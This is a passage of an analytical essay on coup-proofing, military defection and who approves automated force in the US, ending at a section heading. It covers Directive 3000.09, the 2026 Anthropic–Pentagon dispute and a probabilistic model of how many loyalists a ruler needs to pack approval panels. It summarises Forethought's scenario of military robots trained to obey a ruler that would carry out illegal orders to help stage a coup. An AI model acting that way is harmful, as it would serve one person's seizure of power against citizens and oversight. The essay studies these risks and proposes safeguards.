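Peaceful campaigns are a harder test of loyalty, since soldiers have less reason to fear unarmed protesters. Several scholars have argued that such campaigns succeed by persuading the regime's supporters to defect. Morency-Laflamme, in *Weathering the Storm*, examined ethnic stacking in Togo, where the regime survived. Neu described how the military in neighbouring Benin abandoned President Kérékou at about the same time. The contrast is consistent with the idea that a stacked army is more willing to repress protesters, but the two countries also differed in other ways, including how their opposition movements treated the officers.

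Cross-country studies of military defection have mostly measured how rulers divide their forces (counterbalancing), which is easier to measure than the forces' ethnic composition. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) summarises earlier work by Dahl and by Lutscher. Dahl found that counterbalancing made military personnel more likely to side with an opposition movement, because it caused resentment and made soldiers harder to monitor. Lutscher found that defection was less likely at a medium level of counterbalancing than at a low or high one.

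Dworschak suspected that these results depended on why a government had divided its forces. India has many separate forces because it faces both Pakistan and several insurgencies, which require different training and equipment. Dworschak calls this kind of division differentiation. India's government has little reason to fear a coup, and none of its forces changed sides in the 1990s despite several conflicts. By contrast, a ruler who fears a coup often limits joint training and promotes officers for loyalty, which leaves his soldiers badly prepared for an uprising. They may then defect because they expect to lose.

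To separate the two kinds of division, Dworschak used an index equal to 2√*j* + Σ*s*², where *j* is the number of ground forces and *s* is each force's share of all personnel. A country with a single force scores 3. Two forces of equal size score about 3.33, while a 90–10 split scores about 3.65. The uneven split scores higher because a small unit can specialise but can do little to balance an army. He then let the effect of the index vary with a separate measure of coup risk, based on the strength of civil society, the regime's legitimacy and recent coups.

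His data cover 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. In countries with a low risk of a coup, the predicted chance of defection fell from 76 per cent at the lowest score to 14 per cent at a score of 5. In countries with a high risk, a higher score seemed to make defection more likely, with an 83 per cent probability that the effect was in that direction.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Defections occurred in only about 22 per cent of the years for which Dworschak knew whether there had been one, so a prediction of 76 per cent probably describes a combination of conditions that is rare in the data. He also had to estimate whether a defection had occurred in 336 of his 928 observations, although his conclusions held up without those estimates. His argument still helps explain the difference between guards and the regular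 army in the five cases. The Republican Guard got better weapons and training than most Iraqi soldiers, so its men had more reason to think they could win.

Tunisia offers a clearer comparison because two successive presidents treated the army differently. President Bourguiba thought a coup unlikely and funded the army well. Its officers resented having to help put down unrest in 1978 and 1984, but there were no reports of insubordination. His successor, Ben Ali, kept the army small and short of money. According to Dworschak, the defections that led to Ben Ali's fall in 2011 began in the units least able to confront large protests. But the 2011 protests were much more widespread than the earlier unrest, so better funding might not have saved him.

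All these counts depend on how the researcher defines defection. Dworschak defines it as part of the security forces breaking away and openly joining the opposition. In Albrecht and Ohl's (2016) broader scheme, soldiers ordered to suppress mass unrest can obey, resist by joining the challengers or staging a coup, or leave the regime by going into exile or staying in their barracks. The soldiers who took off their uniforms in Damascus in 2024 left the regime in this sense, but a dataset that counts only soldiers who joined the rebels would omit them.

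This omission is serious when the studies are applied to officials who must approve automated force, because such an official could refuse simply by not answering. That is closer to staying in the barracks than to changing sides. Studies that count only open defection could therefore underestimate how often these officials would refuse, and a low defection rate does not prove that loyalists always obey.

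### Fewer coups and more civil wars

A ruler who weakens his army to prevent a coup may leave it unable to put down a rebellion. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, tested this with data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. He counted a civil conflict when fighting between the government and another party killed at least 25 people in a year. He measured coup-proofing by the effective number of ground forces capable of deterring a coup.

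A typical country with one such force had a 1.1 per cent chance of a new conflict in a given year. The chance was 1.8 per cent with two forces, 3.2 per cent with three and 5.9 per cent with four. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one new conflict in a decade would be about 10 per cent with one force and about 46 per cent with four.

Powell describes several ways this could happen. Purges drive experienced men into the opposition. The ruler gives money and weapons to the guard, but refuses to risk it against rebels. Mobutu, the ruler of Zaire, kept his best-trained presidential division out of the Shaba conflicts and the first Congo war while his regular army fought badly. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi forbade the regular army to form division-level commands. His officers had to improvise these commands in the field during the war with Chad in the 1980s, which Libya lost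 despite having far better weapons.

Stevens's rule in Sierra Leone shows that the same policy can protect a ruler from coups and still leave the country vulnerable to rebellion. De Bruin counts him among the rulers who counterbalanced successfully. Powell notes that he kept power for seventeen years with the help of a paramilitary unit that had modern weapons and Cuban advisers. Stevens eventually disarmed the regular army, and Powell finds it unsurprising that the country later became vulnerable to rebellion. Stevens had left office before the civil war began in 1991, so the policy did him very little harm.

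Some rulers may accept this bargain knowingly, because officers in the capital can remove a president overnight, while distant rebels may take years to reach him, if they ever do. Powell argues that some leaders are indifferent to an insurgency or even benefit from one. Shortly before Mali's March 2012 coup, soldiers complained that their president wanted to fight a war against the rebels in return for staying in power.

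Dworschak's objection also applies to Powell's measure. A government may have four forces because it fears its officers or because it expects trouble in four places. Powell controlled for income, population, mountainous terrain, oil exports, recent conflict and several other conditions, but it would have been hard to control for a rebellion that the government saw coming. The relationship was statistically significant under all seven ways of calculating the uncertainty, although in three of them only at the 10 per cent level. This is fairly good evidence that divided forces and civil conflict go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

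De Bruin asked when a coup attempt turns into a civil war. Few do, but the risk is higher if the ruler has an armed counterweight. She compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which grew into a civil war. A guard's willingness to resist makes it useful to the ruler, but it can also prolong the fighting if neither side wins quickly.

Officers may also give up on coups and rebel from outside the capital, where they can prepare as they choose, away from the ruler's surveillance. Inkstick, a publication on security policy, reports McLauchlin's later conclusion that regimes built around one person are especially prone to rebellions by units that split from the army. The RSF's war with the army fits this pattern only loosely, since Bashir was no longer in power.

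### What the data cannot settle

Researchers cannot assign guards and loyal officers to rulers at random, so some of these comparisons will always mix the effects of coup-proofing with those of the dangers that led to it, no matter how many countries they include. Knowing exactly when each ruler created a force and what he knew about the threats against him would help, but rulers have little reason to record either honestly.

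Coups are also hard to count. Ben Hammou (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, investigated reporting bias in the records for Syria, Saudi Arabia and Jordan, and warned that apparent differences between countries may reflect how Western scholars study them as well as their politics. A closed regime can arrest plotters without announcing it. If coup-proofed regimes are better at discovering plots early and keeping them secret, they will look safer from attempts than they are. This could affect Powell's finding that counterbalancing deters coups, and would make Saudi Arabia's quiet decades hard to interpret.

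Datasets cannot include plots that were abandoned before anyone could report them. If an officer estimates the strength of the guard and gives up, his decision may be the best evidence that the guard works, but it goes unrecorded. Coup attempts are therefore an unusual sample, made up of plotters who thought they could win or were desperate enough not to care. A guard might look ineffective because it had already discouraged the more cautious plotters.

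*Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025) points out that discontented soldiers mutiny as well as attempt coups, and that few researchers have studied mutinies with data. Mutineers usually want better pay or conditions and do not try to take over the state. A ruler who has faced no coups may still have had soldiers who refused orders until he paid them.

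Stacking is even harder to quantify. Allen and Brooks object that scholars often use one name for distinct practices and treat ethnic identity as fixed, although rulers can change which identities matter or combine several of them. Some rulers have also sought loyalty from people with no ties to them. The Ottoman sultans filled their elite household troops with Christian boys they had taken from their families and forcibly converted. A dataset of rulers who favoured their own ethnic group would not capture that method. A ruler could use a similar one to choose who approves automated force.

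## Who approves automated force today, and who appoints them

Automated force may need a person's approval at three points. Senior officials can approve a type of weapon before the armed forces receive it, a commander can approve a mission and set its limits, and an operator can approve each strike. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires officials to approve many autonomous weapons before anyone may use them, but it does not require anyone to approve each strike.

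### What the directive requires

A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a drone that finds and attacks any tank of that model is autonomous.

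Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces can use it in operations. The under secretary of defence for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. At either stage, any of the three can in principle block a weapon. They must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed it and that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

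An approved weapon must be approved again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. A drone approved for attacking tanks abroad would probably need another review before the Pentagon could use it against crowds at home. But the directive binds only the Defense Department, so a police force could buy a similar machine without asking any of these officials.

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles. Whether a weapon needs senior review therefore depends on how the Pentagon classifies it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

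In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. An under secretary whose colleagues objected to a weapon could therefore ask the deputy secretary to proceed without their consent. The directive does not define urgent need. Nouri al-Maliki's power to approve urgent targets alone had the same weakness, although it covered individual raids, while the American waiver covers whole types of weapon.

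Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver as a loophole. It cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The Pentagon has disclosed little about its use of the process since, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these officials has ever refused a weapon.

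Once the forces have a weapon, responsibility passes to commanders. They must use it in line with its testing and approval, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The commander's order to launch may be the last human decision if a drone swarm chooses its own targets within those limits.

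An operator can refuse to attack with a semi-autonomous weapon by doing nothing, because he has to select the target. A supervised autonomous weapon will attack unless he intervenes. A soldier can withhold force from the ruler by staying in his barracks, but an operator who walks away from a supervised autonomous weapon leaves it able to attack.

### Who holds the posts, and who can remove them

In February 2026 the deputy secretary was Steve Feinberg, the under secretary for research and engineering was Emil Michael, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment was Michael Duffey. The Senate had confirmed Elbridge Colby as under secretary for policy and General Christopher Mahoney as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2025. The president nominates people for all five posts. He can dismiss the civilians at will and can also remove senior officers, as Donald Trump did in February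 2025 with General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

The Senate can therefore block a nominee it distrusts, but it cannot stop the president from removing an official who refuses him. Acting officials can also fill vacant civilian posts, though American law limits who may serve and for how long. Maliki faced no such limits in practice, and some of his acting commanders stayed for years.

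The directive has no rule about appointing or removing the reviewing officials, and it does not protect one who refuses approval. An under secretary who refused would probably risk no more than his job. An operator or commander could go to prison for refusing an order that a court later finds lawful, even though American military law expects soldiers to disobey a clearly illegal order.

The review has little protection either, because it is department policy rather than statute and the defence secretary can rewrite it. The deputy secretary, who grants the waivers, also signed the 2023 version.

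Some of these officials have reasons other than loyalty to the president to approve weapons. Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and SecurityWeek describes him defending the military's effort to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles. He is responsible for getting such weapons developed and is also one of the officials who must approve their development. Any official with both duties has an interest in approving the weapons, though Michael may still judge each one carefully.

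### The dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies the software for a weapon can refuse too, at least until the government finds another supplier. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed. One was on the mass surveillance of Americans, and the other was on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations.

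Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) describes a meeting that month between Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Feinberg, Michael and Duffey also attended. Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let a company set the terms for operational decisions or object to individual uses. He also raised a claim, which Amodei denied, that Anthropic had complained to a partner about the use of Claude in the raid to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

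Amodei (2026) gave his reasons for refusing on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them, and that without proper oversight they could not be relied on for the judgement that professional troops show every day. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research on reliability. It had also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force it to remove the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

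The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave its side the same day. According to Security Management, he wrote that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, but did want to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". In the fuller version quoted by Common Dreams, he called this a common-sense request that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising operations and putting troops at risk. Michael later said he needed a steady partner who was "not going to wig out in the middle". Commanders have good reason to worry that a supplier might withdraw its software during a war, because that could get soldiers killed.

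Both sides said they wanted humans involved, at least for now, but they disagreed about who could insist on it. The Pentagon would be bound by the law and by its own directive, which it could revise. Anthropic wanted the limit in a contract that the Pentagon could not change alone. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026), the company found that the last wording it received made almost no progress on either restriction.

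On 27 February Hegseth announced he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'* reports that this barred nearly every company doing business with the Pentagon from working with Anthropic, and that the president had told the government to stop using its products. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it much more narrowly, as covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Days later Anthropic sued to undo the designation (Associated Press, *Anthropic sues Trump administration seeking to undo supply chain risk designation*, 2026).

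A president does not appoint a private company's managers and cannot dismiss them. Anthropic was in this way like the American advisers in Iraq, who could restrain Maliki's counterterrorism force partly because he had not chosen them. But a government can punish the company and hire another supplier. A fair objection to giving a company a veto is that nobody elected its managers, who might use it for their own purposes. Amodei seems to have accepted part of this objection, since he said that private companies had no place in operational decisions and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Such a restriction might have kept Claude out of a fully autonomous weapon, but it would not have stopped a willing operator from carrying out an unlawful strike.

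### New rules and a new command

On 5 June, the government moved to settle the question for all suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on or prevent its use. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The stated purpose is to protect troops from losing their tools in a conflict, but the memorandum also leaves the power to refuse almost entirely with people inside the government. It makes commanders and agency heads, whom the president can remove, responsible for protecting civil liberties.

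The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and ordered an annual review of it. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited the human judgement of commanders and operators. He worried mainly about friendly fire, civilian deaths and enemies manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded in haste. These are dangers of weapons doing something their commanders did not intend. The directive's review also deals mostly with such dangers, and it gives much less protection against a weapon that does exactly what an abusive commander wants.

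Congress has considered putting the review into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes provisions requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents to Congress, but the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve. A statute would prevent a defence secretary from abolishing the review by himself, though the president would still nominate the reviewers.

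The Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together. On 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star headquarters for autonomous and robotic weapons across all the services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it needs legislation and that the target date is 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a 7 January deadline for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the legislation. The two men setting up the command report directly to Hegseth.

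This organization's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces with industry and the rest of the military. It is not a parallel guard unit, and nothing suggests that its purpose is to protect the president from the army. But if it also came to control how the armed forces used drones, the choice of its commander would matter far more than it does while each service runs its own.

### The dismissal of the military's senior lawyers

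Lawyers take part in all these decisions but don't have the final say. The directive requires a legal review before the senior officials approve a weapon, and military lawyers advise commanders on whether a mission or a target is lawful. A commander can overrule his lawyer, but the lawyer's advice may come up later at an inquiry or a trial.

On 21 February 2025, the night Trump removed General Brown, Hegseth announced that he was seeking new judge advocates general, the most senior uniformed lawyers, for the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said in an interview that the lawyers he was removing were not well suited to giving recommendations when lawful orders were given. He told reporters that he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks.

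Critics answered that a military lawyer sometimes has to be a roadblock, because the job includes telling a commander that an order would be illegal. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that someone who was going to break the law would first get rid of the lawyers. Others feared that junior lawyers would become more cautious after seeing what had happened to their superiors.

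A defence secretary can have legitimate reasons to replace his advisers, and lawyers can be too cautious as well as too compliant. Hegseth did not publicly identify any advice that had led to the dismissals, and no public evidence connects them with autonomous weapons. The dismissals show that the head of the department could empty these posts in one evening, but not that he was packing them with loyalists. American law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of the judge advocates general, but it did not prevent their dismissal.

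### When approval comes too late

Critics of AI targeting argued in 2026 that a human's final approval may come too late to matter, even if nobody has chosen the approver for loyalty. Before an operator sees a target, software may have searched the sensor data, identified possible targets, ranked them and discarded some. The operator then sees a recommendation and may have only seconds to respond. He cannot judge what the software left out, and he has little basis for disagreeing with what it shows him. If he approves nearly everything, the software and its designers in effect determine the targets.

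Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review even if it finds, tracks, identifies and prioritises targets and times its own fire, as long as the operator still decides which targets to select. The directive covers only weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it altogether. Gallego also asked about such recommendations in the letter. The people who decide what data the software uses, and how certain it must be before it recommends an attack, may have more influence over who dies than the operator does, but they do not hold approval seats.

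This argument is strongest where the operator depends on the machine to identify people. It is weaker for an order to fire on a crowd in the capital, because an operator with a camera can see the crowd and doesn't need a ranking of targets to know what he has been asked to do. If human approval is meant to restrain a ruler, the most important case may be one in which a late approval can still restrain him, provided the weapon waits for it.

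Approval of a weapon type comes too early, because officials who approve a drone for a foreign war cannot know who will command it ten years later, or against whom. An honest reviewer could approve a well-tested weapon and still give a future ruler the weapon he needs.

### Proposals to divide control

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the danger that a leader could replace soldiers with machines loyal only to him. In one scenario, a head of state pushes for military robots that obey him as commander-in-chief. The builders train the robots to follow both him and the law, without making clear which comes first. In some situations the robots would carry out illegal orders, including orders that helped him stage a coup. A conscientious approver might not help much in that case, because the ruler could order the robots directly.

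The paper's main rule for military AI is that no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. It notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces could not intervene, so the limit would have to be low. It proposes putting small groups of weapons under separate officers, requiring several people to approve the use of large groups, and giving a court a veto.

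Each measure would make a ruler's task harder. Separate officers would each control too little to seize the capital alone, much as Saddam Hussein tried to ensure that no tribe held enough of any one security branch to threaten him. Having several approvers would require a ruler to fill more seats with loyalists, though the number he needed would depend on the voting rule. But dividing control does not settle who appoints the people who share it. If one commander can dismiss every officer in charge of a small group, he can replace any who refuse.

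A president cannot quickly fill a court with his own choices, because American federal judges serve for life and earlier presidents appointed many of them. But a judge cannot review a strike that takes seconds, so a court veto is probably limited to large deployments. The government could also get around the veto if it were free to try a second judge after the first refused, as the Iraqi counterterrorism force apparently did in the case of the mayor Najm al-Harbi.

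Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. They thought some would be harder to remove, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces by technical means. Fourteen months later, the White House ordered agencies to make sure no company could prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. If agencies carry out that order fully, an American supplier will no longer be able to enforce such terms against the military.

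They also recommended that governments buy military AI from several providers. The June memorandum also tells agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, but its reasons are speed and a secure supply. Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to build secret loyalties into a whole army, but it also makes each one easier to replace if it refuses.

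## How many loyalists it takes to control soldiers or approval seats

A ruler needs more loyalists if several people must approve an order than if one person decides, but still far fewer than he would need to control a country with soldiers. Quinlivan estimated how many men a ruler can draw from his own group, and the same calculation applies to approval seats.

### How many men a community can supply

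Quinlivan measured a group's ability to control a country by the number of security men it could supply per 1,000 inhabitants. In his figures, Alawites were about 12 per cent of Syrians, or 120 in every 1,000. Men aged 20 to 39 were about 11.4 per cent of all Syrians, and he assumed the same share among Alawites. That gives 13.7 Alawite men of that age per 1,000 Syrians. Adding men in their forties raises the figure to 18.4.

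To judge whether that was enough, he needed to know how many men it takes to keep order. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995) gives figures for several places. The United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people. India used 5.7 soldiers and police per 1,000 against Sikh militants in the state of Punjab. The British used about 20 per 1,000 in Northern Ireland and in Malaya, where in 1952 they had more than 111,000 full-time soldiers and police for 5.5 million people. He argued that the number needed depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the force has to protect people where they live and cut the guerrillas off from their support.

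Even if every Alawite man between 20 and 39 had joined the security forces, Syria would have had only 13.7 Alawites in uniform per 1,000 people by Quinlivan's calculation, well short of the British ratio. With Syria's age structure, a group would have to make up about 17.5 per cent of the population to match the British ratio. No ruler could take every young man from the farms and workshops. If half of the Alawite men had served, the figure would have been 6.8, slightly more than India's ratio in Punjab, where critics accused the security forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment estimate puts Alawites at only about 10 per cent of Syrians, which would reduce Quinlivan's 13.7 to 11.4.

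The figure of 20 per 1,000 is a rough guide. Quinlivan called his cases suggestive, not definitive, and the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) notes that there were only 13. A regime that has already frightened most people into obedience may need fewer men, and no ratio may be high enough for one that is losing a civil war.

Whether a community can fill army units depends on its absolute size. A division has roughly 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers. In Iraq, men aged 20 to 39 were 13.9 per cent of the population, so a community would need more than 70,000 people to fill one division, even if every man of that age joined.

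Saddam Hussein's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population of roughly 22 million in the late 1990s. That gives about 22,000 members, including about 3,000 men aged 20 to 39, too few to fill a third of a division. Policing Iraq at the British ratio would have taken 440,000 people. These population figures are uncertain, but even if the tribe had about 35,000 members, as some estimates suggest, it would have had fewer than 5,000 men of that age.

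This is why Saddam had to recruit from well beyond his own tribe when he expanded the Republican Guard. Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of Iraqis, could have supplied nearly 28 men per 1,000, enough to match the British ratio if almost three-quarters of those men had served. But a ruler has less in common with the members of a larger community, and this one included the tribes Saddam had learned to distrust.

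### How many people the seats require

In an invented example, a country has 20 command centres for its armed drones and robots, and each centre has five approval seats. Four shifts, each working 42 hours, cover the week. Filling every seat on every shift takes 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 people, or perhaps 500 with cover for illness and leave.

Saddam's tribe could have filled the 400 seats with about one in eight of its men in their twenties and thirties. A large village of about 2,900 people would have just enough men of that age to fill them. A ruler could use an even smaller community, because approvers don't have to march or fight and could include women and older men.

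The number of approval seats also need not grow with the population. A country with twice as many people needs about twice as many police, but it might run twice as many machines from the same 20 centres. The example may still underestimate how many approvers the ruler needs. If each decision took a long time, or the machines needed approval very often, he might need ten times as many, or 4,000 people. That is more than the tribe's men aged 20 to 39, but still less than 1 per cent of the 440,000 he would need to police Iraq at the British ratio.

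The pressure to recruit more widely would therefore largely disappear, and the ruler could be much more selective within his own group. Saddam would have benefited from this, because several houses of his tribe had turned against him. Baram describes General Maher Abd Rashid, a hero of the war with Iran whose daughter married Saddam's son Qusay. Saddam put Rashid under house arrest at the end of the war, and the family suspected Saddam of arranging the helicopter crash that killed one of Rashid's brothers. Two other brothers remained important officials. Another general from the tribe, Thabit Sultan, refused in 1987 to address two of Saddam's cousins as "my Lord", because he considered them upstarts. The regime demoted and retired him, and executed him in 1993.

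A ruler with a large army may have to keep employing men from families like these. If he had only 400 approval seats to fill and 3,000 candidates, he could exclude half the tribe and still have almost four men to choose from for each seat. The machines would also need technicians, probably thousands, and he would have to find most of them elsewhere. Technicians might sabotage the machines or walk out, but nobody would ask for their consent before each use of force.

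He might not need all 400 approvers to be loyal either. If he knows the rota, he can wait to give an order until a loyal shift is on duty, so he would need to pack only one shift at each centre, or 100 people in total. If a single centre controls the machines in the capital, and he cares only about the capital, he needs five people, or three if only three of the five have to agree.

### How the voting rule changes the number

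Suppose a centre has *n* approval seats on duty and the ruler has packed *m* of them with people who never refuse him. Each of the other approvers refuses a particular order with probability *r*, independently of the rest. If consent must be unanimous, the order goes ahead only when all *n* − *m* of the others agree to it. The probability that at least one of them blocks it is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *m*)

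Suppose all five members of a panel must approve an order, and each independent member has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. The 20 per cent is only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such people would refuse. If loyalists hold none of the seats, all five members consent with probability 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the panel blocks the order about 67 per cent of the time. If loyalists hold four seats, the one remaining independent member blocks it 20 per cent of the time. If they hold all five, the order always goes ahead.

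The rule could instead require several refusals to block an order. If it takes *k* refusals, the probability of blocking is the chance that at least *k* of the *n* − *m* independent approvers refuse:

Σ C(*n* − *m*, *i*) *r*^*i* (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *m* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n* − *m*

Here C(*n* − *m*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people from the independent approvers. The table gives the results for five seats and the same 20 per cent chance of refusal.

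| Seats packed | One refusal blocks | Two refusals block | Three refusals block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 26% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 59% | 18% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To be certain of getting his way, the ruler has to fill *n* − *k* + 1 seats with loyalists. On a five-seat panel, that means all five under unanimity, where one refusal blocks an order, but only three under majority rule, where blocking takes three refusals. The two independent approvers left under majority rule can object but can't stop anything, though their presence might lead an outsider to think the ruler had tolerated some opposition.

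Majority rule is a weak check in this example even before the ruler appoints any loyalists. One approver deciding alone would block 20 per cent of the orders, while five deciding by majority would block only 5.8 per cent. When each approver is more likely to consent than refuse, enlarging a majority panel makes it less likely to block an order.

The reverse is true when most people would refuse. If an order is so shocking that each independent approver has an 80 per cent chance of refusing it, a majority vote among five of them blocks it 94 per cent of the time. Majority rule could therefore work well against an obvious massacre, as long as the ruler has not already packed the panel. If he has filled two of the five seats with loyalists, the figure falls to 51 per cent, and if he has filled three, it falls to zero. If approval must be unanimous, one independent approver among four loyalists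 would still block the order 80 per cent of the time.

To control every shift across the 20 centres, a ruler would need 400 loyalists under unanimity and 240 under majority rule. A tribe of 22,000 could supply either number, so unanimity would do little to make loyalists scarce. Its advantage is that a single member wrongly judged loyal could block approval on their shift.

Unanimity has a serious drawback, however, because a single mistaken refusal blocks a sound order. If each member of a five-person panel wrongly refused 5 per cent of sound orders, through tiredness or a misread screen, for example, the panel would block about 23 per cent of them under unanimity and about 0.1 per cent under majority rule. Armed forces that had to defend themselves against a foreign enemy would have good reason to reject unanimity. A state could require it only for force against its own population, where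 a mistaken delay is usually less dangerous, but somebody would then have to decide which orders fell into that category.

### Refusals that come together

The formula's least realistic assumption is that each person's decision to refuse is unrelated to the others'. Approvers on one shift look at the same pictures and probably talk to one another, and one refusal may encourage others. In the extreme case, the independent approvers always agree, so there is a 20 per cent chance that all of them refuse and an 80 per cent chance that none does.

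If all five approvers would refuse the same orders, an unpacked panel would block 20 per cent of orders under either rule. This is much worse than the 67 per cent that independent approvers would block under unanimity, but better than the 5.8 per cent they would block under majority rule. Under unanimity, the ruler would gain nothing by packing four seats, because the fifth approver would still refuse every order that all five would have refused. Under majority rule, he would gain nothing until he packed a third seat, which would let him get every order approved.

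Real panels would probably fall in between. Suppose half of all orders are ones that nobody would refuse, and each approver refuses each of the others with probability 0.4. The average chance of refusal is still 20 per cent, but an unpacked panel now blocks 46 per cent of orders under unanimity and 16 per cent under majority rule.

According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. They were reacting to the same crisis, so their refusals were presumably not independent.

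Loyalists can refuse together too, especially if they are related. After Saddam's regime executed the air force general Mazlum al-Dulaymi, some of his kinsmen reportedly staged an armed revolt at the Abu Ghurayb military base, according to MERIP, and Saddam sacked his defence minister. In Syria, sheikhs called their followers out of Rifaat al-Assad's force, which had a similar effect without bloodshed. A ruler who fills all five seats on a panel from one clan risks losing them all if he offends that clan.

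The ruler could reduce this risk by choosing each of the five approvers from a different family. Every family would then have a veto if approval had to be unanimous, but under majority rule he could offend two of them and still get his orders approved. A ruler who does not fully trust his loyalists therefore has a reason to prefer majority rule, and he could reasonably defend it in public as a way to prevent mistaken refusals.

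### Loyalists who sometimes refuse

The calculation so far assumes that a packed approver never refuses, but nobody can be certain of that. If each loyalist refuses with a small probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that a panel blocks an order under unanimity becomes

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m* (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *m*)

With all five seats packed and *q* at 5 per cent, the panel blocks 23 per cent of orders, slightly more than the 20 per cent it blocks with four completely reliable loyalists and one independent approver. If *q* is 1 per cent, the packed panel blocks about 5 per cent. Under majority rule, five loyalists who each refuse 5 per cent of the time would almost never block anything, because three of them would have to refuse the same order.

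An operation across the whole country would need approval from all 20 centres, so 100 people would have to consent. Even if each of them refused only 1 per cent of the time, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one refusal. That refusal would protect the people in one area, but the other centres could carry on unless the plan needed every centre.

We cannot reliably estimate *q* from the history of guards and commanders. Thabit Sultan refused to call a cousin of the president "my Lord", but this does not show whether he would have refused to fire on a crowd. The value is also unlikely to stay constant, since loyalists may all start refusing once they expect the ruler to fall, as Bashir's security committee did. A ruler could then see no refusals for years and still learn very little about what his approvers would do in a crisis.

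### Replacing a refuser and asking again

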